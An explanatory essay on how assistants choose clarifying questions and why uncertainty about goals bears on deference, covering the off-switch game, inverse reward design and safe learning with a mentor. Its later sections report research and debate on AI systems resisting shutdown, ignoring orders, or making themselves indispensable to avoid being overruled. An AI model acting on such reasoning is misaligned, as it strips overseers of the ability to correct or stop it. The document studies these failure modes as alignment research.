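When several questions are available, a common method is to pick the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the goal. Researchers measure this uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the assistant is sure of the goal and highest when all the possible goals are equally likely. The expected drop in entropy after hearing the answer is called the information gain. This method has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how good each outcome would be. It also favours questions that people can answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the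 information gain is higher when the assistant can't predict the answer and lower when the person would be unsure how to answer.

Information gain wrongly treats all uncertainty as equally important. Suppose the assistant now knows that the homeowner wants strip lights, but it is unsure about two other things. The homeowner is equally likely to want any of four nearly identical shades of white for the casing, and the wrong shade would reduce the value of the result by 0.4. There is also a 10% chance that the homeowner doesn't want anyone drilling into the cabinets their grandfather built, in which case fitting the lights would be worth −40.

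| Question | Uncertainty removed | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Which shade of white? | 2 bits | 0.3 |
| May the electrician drill into the cabinets? | 0.47 bits | about 4 |

At a cost of 1, the question about the shade isn't worth asking, although it removes four times as much uncertainty. Reward learning researchers have noticed the same problem. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that aiming only to reduce uncertainty about the reward can waste expensive questions that don't help find the best behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes reducing entropy as the leading method for choosing questions, but discusses evidence that it may be the wrong objective.

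*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the realistic example of a planner at a sweet factory who wants the most profitable blend but has records with old ingredient prices. Using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the estimate of the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about it would improve the forecast but not the plan. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and without it even the safest blend could fall 9.3% short of the best.

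A question's value also depends on what information the assistant already has. In another of their tasks, a dispatcher plans rides for two vehicles, and one must return by 10:00 instead of the 11:40 in the records. A planner that has only the records can lose 35% by missing this fact, even with the safest plan. One that has all the other missing facts loses less than 1%. By contrast, an unrecorded 25-minute limit on rides matters only once the planner has the other missing facts. An assistant should therefore recalculate the value of each remaining question after every answer instead of working through a list written in advance.

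Language models are not yet good at judging which questions are worth asking. Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that did not, and let models question a simulated person before planning. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the useless ones. On most of the larger tasks, this difference disappeared, even though OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there.

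Choosing clarifying questions by the value of the information they provide, instead of by information gain, mostly reduces the number of questions asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built both kinds of assistant, identical except for what they tried to maximise, and gave them ambiguous factual questions to answer for a simulated user. With a small Llama model, the assistant that estimated the value of information reached its best accuracy score, 0.55 out of 1, after 5.6 questions on average. The one that maximised information gain asked as many as 9 and never scored above 0.54, so its user answered several more questions without getting more accurate results.

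An assistant can also vary the form of a question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, rank two actions or demonstrate a safe one. It chooses the form based on how much it is likely to learn, the effort required and the chance that the person will reply. For example, a homeowner might choose between two sketches but ignore a request to draw one. Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method only in simulation and assumed that every reply was accurate.

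### Asking about what the person taught badly

An assistant can also misjudge a question's information gain because its belief about what the person wants is wrong. If a homeowner has carefully shown the assistant where they need light but paid no attention to glare, the assistant may conclude that they don't mind glare. It will then have little reason to ask.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in October 2026, addressed this problem with a robot arm that learns from demonstrations. Someone showing the robot how to carry a cup of coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot sorts the features of the task into three groups and adjusts its belief about how much each one matters:

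- It keeps what it learned about features that the person taught consistently.
- It discards what it learned about relevant features that the person neglected, and treats any weight for them as equally plausible.
- It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have a weight close to zero.

The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair with the highest information gain. Because its remaining uncertainty is now about the neglected features, its questions automatically focus on them. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

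In simulation, Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of neglected features across two tasks. After five questions, the robot's behaviour scored 13.0% higher on average than with the standard method, which trusts all the demonstrations equally. After ten questions, it scored 11.3% higher. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

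Twelve people then answered ten questions per task, with and without the adjusted belief and with and without the explanation. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload, though participants didn't significantly prefer having them.

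This is good evidence that focused questions help, but in the user study the robot received the correct list of neglected features. In practice it would have to work out the list itself, which is difficult. In the simulations, where it did so, mistakes in the list hurt its early performance. Explanations also had a drawback when the simulated teacher had neglected only one feature. Telling the teacher to look only at that feature helped at first but later held the robot back, because the teacher's answers no longer showed how to trade that feature off against the others. One participant in the user study was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature.

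### Estimating a language model's doubt about a request

The robot's belief is a set of probabilities over a few weights. A language model has no ready-made list of possible meanings for "make the kitchen brighter", so a developer has to get the model to produce one.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that prompts a language model for five possible intentions behind a request and has it score how well each fits the conversation. The assistant turns the scores into probabilities, simulates how a user with each intention would answer a clarifying question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next response. This provides all the inputs for the value-of-information rule, although every number comes from a language model's judgement.

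Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, simulate the user's answers instead. Sampling several replies to the original request and checking whether they agree would mix up two kinds of doubt, since a model might give five different figures for Whitney Houston's Grammy awards because the question is ambiguous or because it doesn't know. Their method, IntentSim, separates these in four steps:

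1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The method computes the entropy of the groups, and a higher value suggests that asking would help more.

For the Grammy question, the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the simulated answers, 80% were awards won and 20% were nominations. For a translation of "There, on the trunk," the answers split 60–40 between the back of a car and a large storage chest. The translation has higher entropy, so it has priority for a clarifying question.

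Zhang and Choi tested IntentSim on translation, factual questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. When it could ask about only 10% of requests, it captured between 6% and 24% of the improvement from clarifying every request, with four of the six settings between 11% and 17%. Choosing at random would capture about 10%. It beat the other methods at identifying which requests clarification would improve in four of the six settings, but its scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. The models, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, are now very old, so the idea may work better with newer ones. A more lasting limitation is that entropy doesn't measure stakes, so a 60–40 split over two shades of white would rank above an 80–20 split over whether to drill.

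*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) has the model rate its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may have low confidence because thousands of shirts are for sale or because the user hasn't mentioned a size. Extra care might solve the first problem, but the agent needs the user to tell it the size. Before each action, the model rates its uncertainty about the request from 0, where the goal is fully specified, to 1, where critical details are missing, and it must ask a question if the rating is 0.5 or more.

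Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a shopping simulation and a household simulation, then measured how well five models asked about the vague tasks and not the clear ones. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and needless questions. In the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68 with separate ratings, which was 73% higher than when models reported a single confidence score (0.39) and 36% higher than when they reported a single score and could also see their earlier ones (0.50). In the shopping tasks, the average was 0.46 with separate ratings and 0.18 with a single score.

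The ratings were unreliable. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's household F1 from 0.64 to 0.07 but raised a DeepSeek model's from 0.72 to 0.88. Models were also too confident that they would succeed, whichever method they used. Average success across all benchmarks fell slightly, from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with separate ratings, and Matsnev suggests that the extra self-assessment used up reasoning that the task needed. The DeepSeek model's success in the household tasks fell much further, from 54% to 23%. A model that recognizes a vague request may therefore still fail to complete it well.

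### Alternatives to asking

An unsure assistant can also guess and say what it has assumed. In the lighting example, it could announce "I'm booking strip lights for under the cabinets" and go ahead unless the homeowner objects. Suppose we subtract 1 if the homeowner has to object, the same as for answering a question. At 80% confidence, announcing the guess beats asking only if the homeowner would catch more than about 92% of wrong guesses before the drilling starts. If the wrong lights are worth −2 instead, catching about 64% is enough. The homeowner has to pay attention to catch them, and people who see many such notices tend to stop reading them.

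Giving several answers to an ambiguous question works well when each answer is short. A reply about Whitney Houston's awards can give both her wins and her nominations. In a sample of ambiguous factual questions that Zhang and Choi examined, 44% had more than one valid answer, such as "When did West Germany win the World Cup?" The best reply is surely a list of the years, and asking "Which time?" would waste the user's turn. For larger jobs, the assistant can ask the user to choose between interpretations. Microsoft advises putting the most probable option first if the list is long, and making sure the options differ enough to be useful.

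A draft can be better than a question because the user has to correct it only when it is wrong. If the assistant is 80% confident, a harmless draft takes less effort from the user on average than a question, as long as correcting the draft takes less than five times the effort of answering the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their assistant asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections when simulated users could correct its answers. It scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections in total, while the version that maximised information gain scored 0.58 but needed 6.9.

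Real people may give less helpful corrections than simulated users. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person who knows the missing facts and judge an agent's plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would fix it. A standard simulated user withheld the fact 7% of the time. An assistant that relies on drafts should therefore be ready to ask a specific question when a correction leaves out the missing fact.

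The assistant can also take a step that is easy to undo, such as suggesting a battery-powered strip light under one cabinet before anyone books an electrician. If the guess is wrong, the homeowner peels it off, so the loss is closer to 2 than to 40 and the assistant can act on a less certain guess. If the homeowner has never had strip lights, a few evenings of cooking under one would also show them whether they like it, which they couldn't have told the assistant beforehand.

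## Why would uncertainty about the goal make a system safer?

A system that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, an example the computer scientist Stuart Russell used in 2016. If someone switches the robot off on the way, the coffee never arrives, so it is more likely to achieve its objective if nobody can reach the switch. The robot has this reason even without a survival instinct.

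Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines under control by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explains that this could fail because a very capable machine whose fixed objective leaves out something people care about may act in advance to keep them from interfering. Russell compares the situation to stories about genies, in which people always use the third wish to undo the first two. A machine that is certain its original objective is right has no reason to let people correct it.

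*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways to keep a system from resisting shutdown. Developers can make it indifferent to shutdown, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, make it prefer to be off, or make it uncertain about its goal. Indifference is hard to get right. Soares and colleagues tried in 2015 and produced, at best, an agent that didn't care whether it disabled its switch or switched itself off.

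Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* argues for uncertainty, and gives developers three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate evidence about them is what people do.

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, meaning everything the person might care about, without being certain what they are. If someone reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine's plan conflicts with those preferences, so the machine has a reason to let them press it.

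### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, checked this argument in a very small assistance game. Suppose the kitchen assistant is considering one action, sending an electrician to drill into the cabinets. The action is worth $U$ to the homeowner. The homeowner knows $U$, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

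- Act at once, without giving the homeowner a say. This yields $U$.
- Propose the action and wait. The homeowner either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the homeowner allows an action worth $U$. The assistant's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

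$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

A rational homeowner allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would do harm. To see what this does to Δ, split the expected value of the action into a benefit $G$, from the cases in which it helps, and a harm $L$, from the cases in which it hurts:

$$G = P(U>0)\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0], \qquad L = P(U<0)\;\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]$$

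Acting at once is worth $G - L$. Waiting is worth $G$, because the homeowner blocks every harmful case. Therefore

$$\Delta = G - \max\{G - L,\; 0\} = \min\{L,\; G\} \ge 0$$

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant believes the action could turn out to be either good or bad. The assistant also has no reason to switch itself off, because it would then lose $G$.

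"Propose and wait" is a yes-or-no clarifying question. An assistant that asks "Shall I book the electrician?" and accepts a no gives the homeowner an off switch for that action. Δ is the question's value of information, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

The result depends on the assistant's doubt. If it were certain that the drilling was worth 10, any chance of a refusal would make waiting worth less than 10, so it would prefer to act at once. If it were also sure that the homeowner would agree, it would be indifferent between waiting and acting.

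The homeowner's decision must also depend on $U$. Suppose lightning might cut the assistant's power while it waits, and the power stays on with probability $q$ whether or not the action is good. Waiting is then worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, and either acting at once or switching off is at least as good. The assistant has a reason to keep the off switch because the homeowner knows something about $U$ and uses that knowledge to decide whether to press it.

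### How reliable does the person have to be?

Suppose drilling is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields an expected $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$, and waiting for a rational homeowner to decide yields $10p$. At $p = 0.6$, acting yields 2 and waiting yields 6.

Now let the homeowner make the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. They allow a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so waiting yields

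$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p - e)$$

Waiting is at least as good as acting when

$$10(p-e) \ge 20p - 10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad e \le 1 - p$$

It must also be at least as good as switching off, which requires $e \le p$. When $p$ is at least one half, the first condition is stricter.

| Assistant's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Waiting, if the person errs 5% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting is still best |
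|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

The assistant leaves the decision to the homeowner only if it thinks the homeowner is no more likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99% sure it is right, it will defer only to someone it thinks is wrong at most 1% of the time, and few people make decisions about their kitchens that reliably.

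A system is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be almost certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead an overconfident car to ignore an adult passenger.

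The limit is also higher when a mistake would be worse, because even an unreliable check is then worth having. If a wrong decision to drill were worth −100 instead of −10, an assistant that was 99% sure would defer to someone who erred up to about 9% of the time.

People may also take more care when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used the noisily rational model, in which the homeowner allows the action with probability

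$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

Here a larger β means a less reliable person, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier formula. Someone who errs 1% of the time over an action worth +10 or −10 would err about 39% of the time if it were worth +1 or −1. When the assistant's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

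where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The term $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is what the assistant would expect to lose if it were overruled at random, as by lightning. The other term is its uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the person's decision responds to the real value of the action. Deference therefore needs both doubt in the assistant and judgement in the person, and more of one can make up for less of the other.

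Real beliefs and errors rarely have such neat shapes. Goals are often all-or-nothing, and people can be biased towards yes or no. Wängberg and colleagues solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error. Let $r_+$ be the chance that the person decides correctly when the action is good, and $r_-$ the chance that they do so when it is bad. Waiting is then worth $r_+ G - (1 - r_-)L$, and it is better than acting when

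$$r_- L > (1 - r_+)\,G$$

The left side is the expected harm the person would prevent, and the right side is the expected benefit they would block by mistake. To apply the rule, the assistant needs five estimates: the chance the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the two reliabilities.

A homeowner who approves everything without reading it has $r_+ = 1$ and $r_- = 0$, which makes both sides zero. The assistant loses nothing by asking, but asking doesn't make anyone safer. The off-switch game therefore gives developers a reason to build systems that make proposals, and also to make those proposals easy to judge.

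*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about uncertainty, using a game in which the person first communicates their preferences and the robot estimates them by machine learning. The robot never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person makes mistakes, it leaves the switch alone only when it has some uncertainty about what they want. A learned model that outputs only a single best estimate of someone's preferences, with no measure of uncertainty, does not meet this condition.

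### Why more doubt is not always better

Making an assistant doubt everything could make it very deferential, but also less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who programs a robot for unknown customers, each of whom gives it an imprecise indication of what they want. The robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait, but made it less useful to the customer because it became worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, and most real assistants have many.

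Under the theorem, then, the assistant's doubt should be calibrated, so that when it reports 90% confidence it is right about 90% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the conditions for deference, along with a sufficiently rational person. The original paper also requires that the person be the assistant's only source of the information it needs. Otherwise the assistant might do better to disable the switch, get the information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

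### Treating a stated goal as evidence

A calibrated system must also be uncertain about the right things. A homeowner who asks for "as much light as possible for under $500" has probably thought about lamps and paint. The request is good evidence of what they want from those, but little evidence of whether they would let someone knock down a wall, even if a neighbour offered to do it for free.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a way to work out which parts of a stated goal to trust. Their system treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the one the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

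In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to cross a map to a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and gives it a small penalty for crossing grass. The robot later meets lava. Alice's reward function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that follows the function literally will drive through the lava if that is the shortest route.

A robot using inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose a reward that would work well on the maps she was thinking about. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote down, $w^*$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. The probability that she would write $\tilde w$ is

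$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here ξ is a route the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\phi(\xi)$ describes the route, for example by counting the squares of each terrain on it. This is the noisily rational model again, where the choice is which reward function to write and a larger β means a more reliable designer. The robot combines this probability with its prior belief to estimate $w^*$.

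Alice's maps contain grass, and her penalty for it affects which way the robot goes, so the robot learns how much she minds grass. The maps contain no lava, so the robot would take the same routes whatever weight she gave lava. A designer who hated lava would therefore have been as likely to write this reward as one who didn't care, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

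This uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks that crossing a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and that the shortcut saves two steps. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. In the off-switch game, uncertainty changed the assistant's behaviour because the assistant could find out more before acting. Alice's robot can't ask, so it needs another reason to be careful.

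Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible weights. The worst case for lava is −10, which outweighs two saved steps, so the robot goes around. They also had to choose a zero point for measuring "worst", because that choice can change which route a worst-case planner prefers. Comparing each route with the average route on Alice's original maps worked best in their initial tests.

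The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided lava that a robot following its stated goal literally would cross. The method also helped when lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on another. Both sensors had been accurate in training, so the robot had no reason to favor either one, and it headed for a target that registered as the target on both.

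A harder version replaced the terrain indicators with 50 numbers describing each square. When the reward came from a formula fitted directly to those numbers, the robot still avoided lava about as well as before. When it came from a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target, and a system can't be uncertain about a distinction that an earlier step has removed.

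Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. It would go around a giant pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned one. The paper suggests using the robot's uncertainty to choose follow-up questions for the designer, and later work such as *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines these questions with cautious planning. The experiments used simulated designers and simple reward functions that add up weighted features. Like other noisily rational models, the paper's model of the designer leaves out systematic mistakes. The robot also can't recover the designer's real goal if that goal isn't among the ones it considers.

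### How often must a system ask if mistakes are permanent?

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but a system that works for years will keep meeting situations its designers didn't foresee. Most learning algorithms handle new situations by trying things and making up for their mistakes later, which a surgical robot can't do. Suppose a system has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The learner can find out which action is which only by trying one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside help or prior knowledge.

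*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that has a mentor. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the learner's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes the probabilities, but it should end up nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

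It needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $\mu(x, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do there, then for some constant $L$ and any other situation $x'$,

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

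They proved that even with this assumption, if the share of rounds in which a learner asks the mentor falls towards zero, then in the worst case its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as $T$ grows, although the mentor would have avoided one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the learner in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks 1,000 times. It then knows the correct action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess adds a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, but the learner makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

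This worst case requires a very erratic mentor, such as a homeowner who would approve jobs costing $510 and $530 but not $520. Plaut and colleagues showed that the problem is solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "approve anything below some price" have a VC dimension of 1. Their result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't concentrated on a few awkward cases, or if the class meets a stricter condition called finite Littlestone dimension.

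The algorithm mostly follows whichever policies have agreed best with the mentor so far. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. Learning the policy keeps the number of wrong actions low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the damage from each one. Both the share of rounds with questions and the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor go to zero as $T$ grows.

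Avoiding disaster isn't enough for a useful assistant, which could do so by never touching the kitchen. Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2025 to learners that must also earn reward, in settings where actions can permanently change what is possible later and nobody resets the world. They compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a learner that ruins the kitchen and then does its best with the ruins still counts as having failed. The average shortfall per step and the rate of asking both go to zero. The number of questions grows roughly as

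$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $n = 1$ this allows questions in about 3% of the first million steps. With $n = 10$ it allows them in about 53%, and the share doesn't fall to 1% until step $10^{44}$. These are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the learner data in advance could improve them considerably. A kitchen takes many more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem shows that a learner can eventually become self-sufficient without giving homeowners a useful estimate of when.

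The algorithm must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to always detecting when it can't handle a situation. No current method can do that. The guarantee only brings the learner close to the mentor's level, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the learner may too.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a different signal for handing over control. Its agent lets a mentor act when the agent's estimate of future reward falls below a set level, and also at random times so that the agent can learn. The agent goes on to do about as well as the best available mentor from all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps.

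Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a system that has nobody to ask and can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing is always worth 0, while following the policy is worth at most 1 and can be arbitrarily bad. The policy is known to work in familiar situations, and its results change gradually as situations become less familiar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, the algorithm's average shortfall from the best possible choices goes to zero.

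They also proved that some caution is unavoidable. An algorithm that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss when extreme situations are common enough. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the system has no safe way to experiment and should do nothing every time. While a homeowner is on holiday, such an assistant could replace light bulbs, but it would leave the cabinets alone until the homeowner came back.

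## When does an uncertain system stop deferring to people?

In the off-switch game, the assistant leaves the decision to the homeowner because it is unsure what they want and expects them to decide well. The game lasts one decision, the assistant's beliefs are accurate, the homeowner knows everything the assistant knows, and asking has no downside. If any of these conditions fails, the assistant may stop deferring even though it is still trying to give the homeowner what they want.

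### Learning can use up the doubt

As an assistant learns from the homeowner, it becomes surer of what they want and has less reason to ask, even though nobody has reprogrammed it. In the earlier example, where an action is worth +10 or −10 and the homeowner errs 5% of the time, the assistant waits when it is 90% sure that the action is good but acts alone when it is 99% sure.

Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a debate about it between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its example, an AI thinks that people might want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue. The AI could now guess between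 the other two goals, with a 50% chance of being right, or let the programmer switch it off and leave people to pursue their own goals. If the AI estimates that people would achieve 70% of the best possible result on their own, shutdown is better than guessing.

An AI that is unsure whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples can refuse to shut down, find out which they want, and then make those, achieving nearly 100% of the possible value. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist the programmer now. Its uncertainty protects people only if it doesn't expect to resolve that uncertainty later without their permission.

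One reply is that people no longer need the AI to defer to them once it has learned what they want, because it will do what they want anyway. This is true if the right goal was among those the AI considered at the start and its model of people was accurate. In the example, people want neither paperclips nor staples, so more evidence only makes the AI more confident in a wrong goal.

Russell objects that this could happen only if someone gave the AI a prior that rules out everything except a few absurd goals. An AI with a broad prior would ask permission, act cautiously and keep observing. Even if the prior left out people's exact goal, it might include one that would give them 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Russell also doubts that the AI can always stay on and keep watching. If doing so uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line,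 the AI can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask about that too.

Yudkowsky argues that the AI will stop investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that any rule people now know how to write for learning human values would by then have led the AI to settle on values far from the real ones. With a perfect rule, the AI would do the right thing but still wouldn't accept correction, so if the rule had a mistake, it would be permanent.

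According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Russell's figure of 99.9% measures how good the result is for people, and a nearly complete list of what they care about doesn't guarantee a result that good. If the homeowner cares about a hundred things and the assistant's list includes only 99 of them, it may sacrifice the missing one completely to improve the others.

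*The Veto Variable* argues that any system with a settled goal, even a kind one, gains by making people less likely to overrule it, and that a system devoted to human welfare could do this without hurting anyone, for instance by making itself indispensable. The exception is a system that expects people's interventions to correct its errors.

### The assistant's model can be wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) used a small game to show how a programming error can defeat an off switch. A system chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to everyone, and a risky one, worth 2 to half of users and −50 to the other half. Users know which half they belong to and can give orders. The programmers wrote the reward function correctly in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% they made a sign error, so the system counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

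The faulty system is still unsure which kind of user it has, but it expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of games, a faulty system is paired with a user it will harm, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95% can't make up for this, because no game is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the faulty system expects to do better by ignoring it.

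Carey then supposed that programmers had hard-coded the system to shut down on command. The user can now order the safe action and, if the system takes the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty system will take a route on which the user never gets to press the switch, if it can find one.

Two obvious fixes also fail. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut down, so the user gets nothing. The programmers could instead set the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the system expects from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch has even a small penalty, but the system will avoid the switch if it gains even slightly by doing so, perhaps by reusing the switch's parts.

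Carey concludes that developers need a small, simple shutdown module that they can verify separately, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors, and that the system has no reason to remove. Adam Gleave, who wrote *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) with Rachel Freedman, replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Gleave's reply is a fair defence of assistance games as a way to build useful assistants, but a weaker defence of them as a replacement for an off switch, which people need most when something else has gone wrong.

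Gleave also points out that full updating and a wrong model make each other worse. An AI that is certain you love vanilla ice cream may interpret your request for chocolate as embarrassment about liking vanilla. If it were still uncertain, it might accept that you want chocolate.

A more ordinary mistake than a sign error is for the robot to have the wrong list of things that matter to the user. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this mistake. In its model, a person gives an order in each round, and the robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far before deciding whether to obey.

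They first proved that, if the robot's model is right, the best robot obeys every order only when the person never makes mistakes. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does better by disobeying some orders, and as it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best.

In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose list of things people care about was too short disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. For instance, an assistant that knows only about light and price can't explain an order to keep a dark cabinet that is expensive to repair, so it treats the order as a mistake. A longer list gives it more ways to explain the order. Robots with irrelevant extra items on their list obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving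 robots a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

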